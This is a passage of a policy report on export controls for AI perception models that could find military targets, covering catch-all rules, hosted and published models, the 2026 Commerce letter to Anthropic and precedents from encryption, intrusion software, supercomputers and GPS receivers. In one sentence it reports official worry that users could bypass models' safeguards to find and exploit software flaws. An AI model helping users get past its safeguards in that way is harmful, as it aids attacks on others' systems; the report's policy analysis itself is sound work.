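The fine-tuning company receives an order from a mapping firm, along with 2,000 thermal pictures, most of them showing tanks and self-propelled howitzers. The order doesn't fit the customer's business, much like a bakery's order for a high-performance computer. The company has to look at the pictures to do the work, so it can hardly claim not to have noticed the weapons. If it asks and learns that the fine-tuned model will guide a munition, the control lists probably cover it and the catch-all is no longer needed.

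The catch-all matters more when the end use is military but has no connection to a weapon. For example, the mapping firm's client might be an army that wants to sort old photographs. If the army is Russian, the company needs a licence, and BIS would refuse it. If the army is Chinese, whether the company needs a licence depends on whether the client is a reconnaissance body, appears on the Entity List or has been the subject of a notice from BIS. A European company with the same order would probably not need a licence under Article 4, because sorting photographs does not incorporate the model into a military item.

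The American test depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the export. If the mapping firm finds a military client a year later, the original sale remains lawful. But fine-tuned models need frequent updates, and each new file is a new export. A company that keeps sending them after learning about the client can no longer claim it didn't know.

Customers of a hosted detector upload a picture and a phrase and receive bounding boxes, but never get a copy of the model. BIS has taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is a service, and not in itself an export of an item. If the same reasoning applies to a hosted detector, the American catch-all controls on items don't apply. The restriction on US persons still applies because it covers services, but only if the customer is in military intelligence or one of the other listed programmes. Under the EU regulation, a lawyer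 could argue either that hosting a model exports it by making it "available" abroad, or that it doesn't because the customer never gets a copy.

Yet the hosting company may be better placed than the fine-tuning company to learn what its customer is doing. A customer who uploads drone video every day and types "artillery" reveals more than most customers would on an order form. But the company may see none of this, because many business customers forbid their suppliers to look at their data. It is unclear whether officials could treat an ordinary privacy policy as deliberate ignorance.

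The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026 to prevent companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. The new rule requires a licence for the chips if a data centre provides such companies with "significant" computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Detection needs far less computing than training an advanced model. At 30 milliseconds per image, a single H200 chip running SAM 3 could process about 2.9 million images a day.

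The company that posts the model file has no order, account or pictures to examine. It may well suspect that some army will download the model, but every knowledge test in the table concerns a particular use or user, so a general suspicion isn't enough. Official notice doesn't help much either, because BIS gives notice of "specific exports" and the publisher doesn't export to one customer at a time. In the United States, these tests may not apply at all, because the catch-all controls on items cover only items subject to the EAR, and a published model may not be.

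The catch-all control is therefore strongest when the customer asks for the most help, because a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer will learn what the customer wants it for. It does little to stop an army that can use the published model as it is.

### How well catch-alls have worked

There is little public evidence on how well catch-all controls work, partly because their successes leave few traces. A company that turns down a suspicious order doesn't apply for a licence, so the order doesn't appear in licensing statistics. Sales to buyers who successfully hide a military purpose don't appear either. The number of refused licences therefore doesn't show how many unlisted civilian goods the controls have stopped, or what share that was of the goods they were meant to stop.

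People who work with the controls acknowledge their limits. According to Stewart, exporters in Britain "rarely know and only occasionally suspect" that a sale is for a weapons programme, and he says the control can't catch everything and shouldn't try to. He lists customs officers among the other safeguards for physical goods, but downloads don't pass through customs. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann notes that officials need methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics to find or prove a violation involving software, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

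Enforcement is easier when the forbidden customer is named on a list. In July 2025 Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The sales included software, and some of the company's employees in China knew who the customer was. The case is good evidence that the United States can punish an intangible export to a forbidden user, but weaker evidence that it can prevent one, because the sales went on from 2015 to 2021.

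Entity List figures mostly measure how active officials have been. BIS added 143 entities in 2025, in March, September and October, and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule for one year* quotes BIS's estimate that a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule would mean about 245 fewer licence applications. That number is small for a rule that caused such alarm. It may be small because few companies trade with these affiliates, or because most would have stopped selling to them rather than apply.

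Trade politics also affects which controls are in force. China listed 16 American entities in April 2025 and later suspended the measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce renewed the suspension for two months from 10 November, under an understanding reached in trade talks with Washington. BIS's own two-month extension for the Affiliates Rule began the day before. Neither suspension reflected a drop in the risk that the organisations would misuse what they bought. An exporter who relies on such lists to identify military customers may therefore miss some whose names are absent for reasons unrelated to risk.

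### Would wider controls help?

SIPRI's Brockmann proposes that states expand their military end-use controls to cover certain high-risk destinations and end users. The controls would apply where there is a risk that an AI model will be misused, diverted, or used in grave violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This would loosen the link to arms embargoes, which now leaves many buyers outside the European rules.

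The United States has already proposed similar controls. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending the limits on US persons to military end users, military production and intelligence bodies. A companion change would have widened the military end-use rule from the items in the supplement to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. It would have applied to a group of arms-embargoed countries and Macau, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposed Rule Expands Scope of Military End Uses and Users*. Comments closed in September 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

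The proposal would make a difference for perception models. The fine-tuning company would need a licence to supply an unlisted model to any Chinese military customer, and the hosting company, as a US person, would need one to provide its service. The obvious objection is the cost of compliance, because a rule that covers every item would require even a company selling office chairs to a hospital to find out whether the army runs the hospital.

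BIS could avoid much of that burden by adding perception software to the existing supplement. It would have to describe the software, which brings back the problem of writing a list entry that doesn't include every chatbot. But an overbroad description would do much less harm here, because it would affect only sales to military customers in five countries. A roof inspection company selling to Chinese builders would need to know that its customers were builders, but could otherwise carry on as before. Expanding the supplement seems the more proportionate of the two changes, though neither would affect the published file.

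### Which uses should a government refuse?

A licence requirement only gives officials the chance to refuse an export. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, treaties set out when they should refuse. For conventional arms, SIPRI's analysis cites the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets criteria for judging whether a transfer might contribute to grave violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to ensure respect for humanitarian law. But there is no agreed norm on which uses of AI in weapons are too dangerous to supply.

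An official might receive three applications to export the same fine-tuned model to a friendly government. One customer wants to mark vehicles in reconnaissance pictures for analysts to check. Another is building a munition that dives on whatever matches "tank". A third wants to rank people in a city as possible targets, with an officer approving each name. The official may feel that these uses are different, but there is no common standard for which to refuse, and an official in a neighbouring country could decide differently. American rules avoid this problem for China and Russia by presuming refusal, but most of the world's military sales go to other countries.

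Brockmann suggests that states should set out which end uses of AI trigger controls and which deserve the most restrictive treatment, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as an example. To follow that advice, governments would have to agree on what a fully autonomous weapon is.

### What the Geneva decision could change

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and gave themselves two years to do it. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties chose "elaborate". Most states favour a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia are reluctant. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided,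 said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with regulation.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on which that expert group found provisional consensus, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under this description, a weapon still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of the target. A munition that is given the word "tank" before launch and then finds and strikes one by itself would therefore count, but the perception model on its own would not.

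Export officials could use this definition even if the instrument never becomes binding. A government could write it into its catch-all as a named end use, so that an exporter who knew a model was going into such a weapon would need a licence whatever the destination. The fine-tuning company could then ask its customer a more precise question than whether the work is "military".

The draft also says that states shall refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which would give officials grounds to refuse exports of complete weapons. The current wording doesn't mention components or dual-use software, so a state that licensed a detector to a foreign arms manufacturer would not obviously violate it. Another passage calls on states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. That would cover swapping in a newer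 detector, but the duty to review falls on the state that has the weapon.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports the later draft of July 2026 as a basis for negotiation, but regrets that it contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One of its concerns is that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify such weapons. The ICRC also wants to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This would exclude objects whose use can change, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

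These two limits would be unusually easy to turn into questions about an open-vocabulary system, because its target profile may be a phrase. "Tank" would be acceptable, but "person" or "bus" would not. An official couldn't apply this test to the model itself, which accepts all three, and would have to find out whether the weapon's designers had fixed the vocabulary before delivery and who could change it afterwards. An arms manufacturer has that information, but a company fine-tuning one component may not.

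## Can a model that anyone can download be controlled?

Export law barely restricts an open-weight perception model once its developer has posted it. American export regulations don't apply to published software, with narrow exceptions, and the European dual-use list leaves out software in the public domain. Governments have more power over private copies, technical help and perhaps hosted versions. For encryption programs and files used to make guns, however, the United States has decided that publication alone doesn't end control. The case for treating perception models the same way is much weaker for a model already on thousands of computers than for one that nobody has released yet.

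### Exports without a shipment

A developer can export technology without sending a file. In the EU, describing controlled technology over the telephone to a person outside the Union counts as an export. American law uses the term "release", which BIS defines to include letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, and exchanging such information in speech or writing.

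Anyone who shares a password or other access information, knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release, needs the same authorisation as for sending the software. But a company that stores an unclassified model on a foreign server has not exported it if the file is end-to-end encrypted to federal standards and the company didn't deliberately choose a country under a US arms embargo.

Technical help can be more valuable to a customer than the model file. For example, an engineer might spend a week showing a foreign buyer how to select and label training pictures. The EU regulation treats this as "technical assistance", but requires authorisation only when it concerns listed items and involves a weapons-related or embargoed military use. Help with an unlisted detector usually needs no authorisation, unless a member state has stricter rules.

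US export controls can apply to sharing technology inside the country. If the company that fine-tunes models for customers hires a Chinese engineer in Boston on a temporary visa and shows her controlled technology or source code, it has made a "deemed export" to China. The EAR classify the export by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR, which cover munitions, count every citizenship the person has held. The EU has no general equivalent, though its rules on technical assistance can apply to help given to a visitor from outside the Union.

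The EAR's deemed export rules cover source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. A file of trained parameters resembles object code, since nobody can read it and see how it works. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to the parameters is probably a release of technology. The question seldom matters for an EAR99 detector, which the Boston engineer could normally see without a licence either way. It matters more for models with their own entry on a control list.

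### How officials find out

Since intangible exports don't pass through customs, officials rely on the exporter's records. American and EU law require exporters to keep these for at least five years, and an auditor can compare them with the company's licences. Access logs show which account opened a file, when, and from what network address. If an account belonging to an employee in Munich downloaded a controlled model from an address in Tehran, the auditor has reason to investigate, though the address alone doesn't prove who was using the account.

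Forensic examiners can also recover deleted messages and compare files by their digital fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical. Fine-tuning changes a model's contents and therefore its fingerprint, so tracing a modified model also takes training records and correspondence.

These methods work only after somebody has a reason to look at a particular company, and often the company itself provides that reason. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and automotive software for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, after Bosch disclosed the exports itself. In the Cadence case, the company's own lawyers had noticed a customer's links to the listed Chinese university. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann similarly says that compliance depends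 on exporters knowing the rules, managing their data and controlling who can access it.

BIS is trying to depend less on such disclosures. It received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers. The money should make audits of companies with private models more likely, but it would do little to control published models, because a log of 50,000 downloads is not evidence of an offence if every download was lawful.

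### What counts as published

The American conditions are in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the regulation. Unclassified software or technology is published, and so outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulation gives these examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants the information;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
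- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public;
- submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar material, with the intention of publishing it if accepted, to co-authors, editors, reviewers, fundamental researchers or organisers of open meetings.

A file that anyone can download and pass on clearly qualifies. Many developers attach licence terms that forbid certain uses, but these arguably don't restrict dissemination. Refusing downloads to applicants from some countries, or forbidding users to share copies, is harder to reconcile with the condition.

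The regulation has two exceptions, which stay subject to the EAR. The first is published encryption software, unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. The second is files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The firearm exception followed a long dispute over Defense Distributed, a Texas group that posted plans for a printable pistol in 2013. People reportedly downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

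Europe sets its conditions in two notes to the dual-use list, which largely follow the Wassenaar text. The General Software Note exempts software that is "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright restrictions don't disqualify it. The note also exempts software that shops or websites sell from stock to anyone, as long as users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts public-domain information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

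In the United States, publishing software removes it from the EAR altogether, including the catch-all controls on items. The European notes on public-domain software apply only to the control list, while the catch-all in Article 4 covers dual-use items that are not on the list. An authority could therefore argue that a public-domain detector still needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going into a weapon in an embargoed country. This argument would rarely work against a company that posts a file for unknown users.

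| Version | Published? | What can still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that anyone can download and share | Yes, in both systems | US: nothing under the EAR. EU: arguably Article 4, if the exporter knows of a covered use |
| Fine-tuned copy that a company keeps private | No | Control lists, catch-alls and, in the US, deemed exports |
| Hosted model that customers query over the internet | No, since customers never receive the file | Disputed: access may not be an export of anything |

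A private, fine-tuned copy of a published model loses the publication exemption, even though nearly all of its training went into the public version. If the company is in the United States, its copy is subject to the EAR like any other unpublished item in the country. If a firm in Seoul downloads the same public model and fine-tunes it there, American law probably doesn't reach the result. The EAR cover some foreign software that contains controlled American software, but a published base model isn't controlled.

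Posting the fine-tuned copy online would not always remove it from export control. Without a public-domain exclusion in the munitions entry for software, a detector modified for a missile seeker could remain a listed item after its maker published it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested the law on hosted models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The government was reportedly worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software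 flaws. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. It also relied on the military-intelligence rule, which concerns countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The letter also departed from BIS's long-standing view, repeated in advisory opinions in 2011 and 2014, that remote use is not an export if the customer gets no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

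The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that answering a user's prompt does not "release" a model's technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies use "distillation", training their own models on a large number of another model's answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. This seems to be a correct reading of the current rules, but Congress or BIS could change them.

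The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the publication exemption. This is less persuasive, because a company can offer a service to every paying customer without publishing the model behind it.

The department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models on 26 June, and *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department was lifting the controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued. The episode left unsettled how the law applies to a company that hosts a detector. A letter forbidding such a company to serve one named reconnaissance unit would fit the military-intelligence rule far better than the Anthropic letter did, but the government would still have to show that answering a query exports something.

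The case is clearer on practical control. Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model worldwide in response to a letter, but no developer could withdraw a file that people had already downloaded.

### Encryption: from munition to public code

Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used some 250 networked computers to find one in three and a half hours. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the strong encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for about three years after copies spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

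US export rules treated the same encryption code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption source code, but ruled that a disk with the code on it was a munition. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List in November 1996, but kept its special treatment by excluding the transferred software from the ordinary guidance on publication (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). BIS's regulations still exempt a printed book of encryption code, but the electronic version remains subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions for public code.

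Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, was one of two people who went to court over encryption code they had written. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had designed, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

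Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough. They returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

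By then the government had largely given way. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a one-time technical review. Anyone could post public source code without a review after sending the authorities its web address or a copy. Posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowledge of a prohibited export. American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales, and they had reason to, since a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

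The remaining encryption controls are mostly paperwork. Since 2021, developers who post encryption source code have had to notify BIS only if it uses non-standard cryptography. Unpublished products still have their own list entries, reporting duties and some licence requirements. BIS also counts making controlled encryption software available online as an export unless the supplier takes precautions, such as checking whether download requests come from foreign government addresses, warning recipients about the rules and having them confirm that they are not government users.

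The weakened products stayed in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on export-era keys, which programmers had never removed. This mostly harmed ordinary users, including Americans, and it resulted from licensing a weaker version of a general-purpose tool.

Controlling perception models is easier to justify than controlling encryption in one respect, because a government could delay a better detector without making existing ones less safe, whereas a weak encryption standard endangers everyone who communicates. Foreign competition is a similar obstacle, however, because developers in China, the United States and elsewhere already publish detectors.

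### Intrusion software: researchers as exporters

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed on controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. Surveillance companies in Europe had been selling such tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The controls covered the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, which sits on the victim's phone or computer.

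Security researchers objected that the technology entry described their daily work. To report a flaw to a software company, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and many of the affected companies are abroad. A multinational's own engineers might have needed licences to discuss a flaw with one another. The tools companies use to test their own networks by attacking them also resembled the controlled systems. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of getting licences under the new controls.

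The public-domain exemption made this worse by favouring the less responsible course. A researcher who published an attack for anyone to read needed no licence, while one who reported it privately to the company that could fix it might have needed one.

BIS proposed its version of the entry in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. The United States then renegotiated the text with the other members, who narrowed it in December 2017. "Command and control" replaced the broader wording about operating intrusion software and communicating with it. The members also excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The United States put the entry into force only in March 2022, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

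The controls had some use. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. Officials had something to license because Hacking Team had named customers and signed contracts, and it sent engineers to help those customers. The control-list entry did the most harm to people who shared knowledge informally, though they had done nothing to prompt it.

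A similar problem would arise if governments controlled detection software based on whether it can find military objects. Groups that clear unexploded shells exchange pictures and models privately, often across borders. An exclusion for clearance and rescue, like the one for vulnerability disclosure, would protect these groups better than a promise to approve their license applications, because they would not have to apply.

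### Model weights: an entry that exempted published files

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first American attempt to put trained model weights on an export control list. It covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. BIS planned to review licence applications with a presumption of refusal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and the rule also covered some closed models produced abroad. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had a licence exception, but it did not apply to exports to arms-embargoed countries.

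The rule left out every open-weight model. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains, it also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold. For example, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations would have needed a licence at first, but the entry would no longer have covered it if a laboratory in any country had then published the weights of a more powerful one. BIS evidently saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one.

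BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it were not. It also found that the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. BIS deleted the model-weights entry on 19 November 2026.

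No list entry for weights has replaced it. The November rule's new controls are on chips. For models, the government has used the letter to Anthropic and a voluntary review of the most advanced systems before release. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review exempts American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

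SAM 3 would have been outside the 2025 entry even if it had met the threshold, because Meta had published it. A lower threshold would not suit detectors either, because computing power is a rough guide to the general ability of a large language model but a poor guide to whether a small model can find a howitzer.

### The argument over open release

The main argument for ending the exemption for some models is that nobody can recall a published file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the premise that developers lose control once they publish the weights, though he thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If a government discovers a year after publication that an army is using the model to find targets, it cannot undo past downloads or prevent further copying. If the model is private or hosted, the government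 can still block the next delivery or query.

The exemption also leaves catch-all controls without the customer they depend on. Supporters of changing the exemption can point to the firearm exception, which shows that the United States will control a published file if it objects to what the file does.

The firearms rule would be hard to adapt to detectors. It applies to files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun or its main component, so it covers very little else. A model that finds trucks outputs boxes on a picture, which can have civilian or military uses. To write an equally narrow exception for detectors, BIS would need to identify ones whose main use is military, and the munitions list probably covers most of those already.

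Free speech is a serious objection to controlling model weights in the United States, but its strength is uncertain. The judges in *Junger* treated source code as speech because programmers read and write it to share ideas. People don't read or write weights, though researchers exchange them to test and build on one another's work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Those protections would presumably be published criteria, quick decisions and judicial review, which courts have long required of systems that license speech.

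Researchers also depend on open models to find out what such models can and can't do. Because Meta had released SAM 3, Dabaja and Celik could show that it fails to find airports in satellite images. Draper built its munitions-clearing system on a published detector. Open testing may also help a foreign army choose a model, but people deciding whether to trust one have no other source of independent error rates.

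Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that the drone swarms in the Russia–Ukraine war developed without American oversight, and argues that limits on American AI would not stop similar work elsewhere. Grounding DINO, for example, is largely a Chinese project. A single government could at most delay its own companies' releases. Wassenaar members acting together could delay more releases, but Chinese developers could still publish theirs because China is not a member.

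Civilian uses are extensive and hard to separate from military ones. Cremean compares AI with ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can go into a bomb but which governments don't ban from trade. The disaster researchers who fine-tuned Grounding DINO to find people from the air started from a published model. In medicine, a team in Toronto fine-tuned Meta's first Segment Anything Model into MedSAM, which outlines organs and tumours in scans. Neither group needed an exporter's permission or had to be a customer worth the cost of a licence application.

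Together, these objections outweigh the case for ending the exemption for today's general detectors. The detectors give a trained army only modest help, their civilian benefits are well documented, and foreign substitutes exist. The balance could change for a future model that was much better than anything public at a specifically military task, such as telling types of armoured vehicle apart in thermal images at long range. Such a model would have fewer civilian users and fewer foreign equivalents.

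### New releases and models already public

Cremean writes that open-source models cannot be subjected to export controls. This is nearly true of a model that is already public, but the developer of an unreleased model still has the only copies, so the two cases need different rules.

Before a release, a government could require notice, a review period or a licence. Notice is the least burdensome, and the United States used it for encryption code for two decades. Officials learn what exists, but notice doesn't stop a release. A review period would let them test a model on the tasks that worry them, but would delay its release. A licence requirement would let them block the release. In the United States, listing a perception model would not be enough to require a licence, because published software falls outside the EAR even if it is listed. BIS would also have to exclude the model from the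 publication rule, as it did with firearm files, and then probably defend that decision in court against claims that it restrains speech.

Any of these should depend on what the new model adds to those already public. SAM 3's release in November 2025 illustrates the calculation:

| Test, with text prompts | Best earlier open detector tested (OWLv2) | SAM 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's benchmark of everyday concepts | 24.6 | 54.1 | 29.5 |
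| Satellite and aerial images (DIOR) | 9.4 | 11.7 | 2.3 |

If officials had blocked the release, ordinary users would have lost most of the 29.5 points, while an army searching satellite pictures by text would have lost about two. The table omits SAM 3's much better results when a person supplies an example, and its tracking of objects in video, both of which an army might value. Low-altitude drone video may also look more like everyday photographs than satellite pictures do. So the military gain was probably larger than two points, but it also benefited civilian drone users.

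A control on first releases would have to be applied again to each new version. If it had begun in January 2026, it could have delayed the SAM 3.1 update that March, but anyone could still have run or improved the original SAM 3. The control becomes less useful as public models improve, much as the 2025 weights entry was designed to shrink in scope.

A rule against downloading or re-posting models that are already public would mostly affect law-abiding users. Controls can still apply to people who help others run or adapt these models, such as an American engineer who helps a Chinese military-intelligence unit run a published detector, or a company that fine-tunes one for a foreign weapon. But an army with capable engineers of its own doesn't need that help.

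## When has controlling a general-purpose component worked?

Governments have tried for decades to keep ordinary components out of weapons while letting everyone else buy them. Of four well-documented cases, controls on chemical precursors, the industrial ingredients of chemical weapons, have worked best, mainly because a treaty also bans the weapons and provides for factory inspections. Controls on satellite-navigation receivers and thermal cameras made some military uses slower or more expensive. Limits on the speed of exported computers probably caused some delay in the 1990s, but officials had to keep raising the limits as ordinary computers caught up.

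A control can prevent the use a government fears, delay it, make it more expensive, or fail. Telling these outcomes apart requires estimating what would have happened without the control, which the governments in these cases seldom tried to do.

### Computers and the PlayStation 2

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they can help a country design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. By the 1990s it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a machine's peak speed under ideal conditions. Exporters needed a licence to sell any machine rated above a set figure to certain countries, including China, India and Russia.

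In the late 1990s the threshold for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton raised it to 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records a later increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. The threshold rose almost sevenfold in the 17 months after Clinton's increase.

The Bush administration told Congress that ordinary servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. It also gave evidence that countries could rival a supercomputer by clustering small computers, which means splitting one calculation among many linked machines. A limit on the speed of a single computer does little to stop countries from building clusters.

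GAO thought the government was relaxing its controls on computers too readily. Its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, challenged the evidence in a Stanford University study that had been central to an earlier decision to relax them. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the restricted countries. Russia, China and India built fast computers of their own, but GAO understood that these had limited capabilities. It concluded that the restricted countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The White House raised the limits again in July 1999, arguing that some machines were "widely available" or "uncontrollable", terms that appeared in no law or regulation.

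By 2001 the disagreement had narrowed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted the official view that clustering would spread computing power, but objected that the president's report did not cover all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new thresholds or assess how those uses would affect national security. This criticism seems right, and it explains why the threshold stopped being meaningful. The computing power needed to simulate a particular warhead doesn't grow when Intel releases a faster processor, but officials set the limit just above the power of computers already on sale, so it tracked the market instead of military risk. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) notes that the government later replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, which did not solve that problem.

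Japan had a similar difficulty with Sony's PlayStation 2. In April 2000, its trade ministry required special permits to export the console, which had gone on sale in Japan the month before. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cites a Japanese newspaper's explanation that parts of the console could process high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of goods with military uses. A console cost $376, so a traveller taking two abroad needed a licence and risked up to five years in prison without one.

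Sony had already sold 1.4 million PlayStation 2 consoles in Japan. Japan's trade ministry had also imposed a permit requirement in March because of the console's encryption, according to Hong (2000), *Loosened Controls*. By 18 April the ministry was simplifying the procedures. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, said, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," as quoted in DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*

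The PlayStation 2 is the closest precedent for an open-vocabulary model, because the concern was about a consumer product's ability to process images. The ministry's rule depended on price and general capability, neither of which had much to do with missiles. There is no good public evidence that anyone built the console into a weapon. But the strict rule lasted only weeks, so we can learn little from it about whether a longer one would have worked.

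Export controls on computers probably delayed some countries' access to the largest machines in the 1990s, but they failed for ordinary computers. GAO's 1998 findings support the claim of a delay, though they don't show how long it lasted or whether it slowed any weapons programme.

### Satellite-navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time and orbit details that satellites broadcast by radio. It needs signals from at least four satellites, and by repeating the calculation it also gets its speed and heading. Weeden (2025), in a history of American policy on the Global Positioning System (GPS), explains that the system began as a military programme but that its planners expected civilian users from the start. Other countries could use the signals too, and *The Global Positioning System*, a 1995 study by the research organisation RAND, described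 a common concern that accurate guidance from GPS would encourage the spread of ballistic and cruise missiles.

The United States restricted GPS receivers that could work at a missile's height and speed. The older rule, reproduced in Inside GNSS's *U.S. Satellite Export Policy Report Retains GPS Restrictions* (2012), put a receiver on the munitions list if it was designed to navigate above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or more. The newer threshold is 600 metres per second for receivers designed or modified for use in the air, according to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a Commerce Department presentation (Kim, 2022). It implements an agreement among members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinates controls on missiles and long-range drones.

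A simple calculation shows why speed is a good test. Ignoring air resistance, an object thrown a distance *R* across flat ground must start at a speed of at least √(*g* × *R*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-kilometre missile:

speed = √(9.8 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres per second

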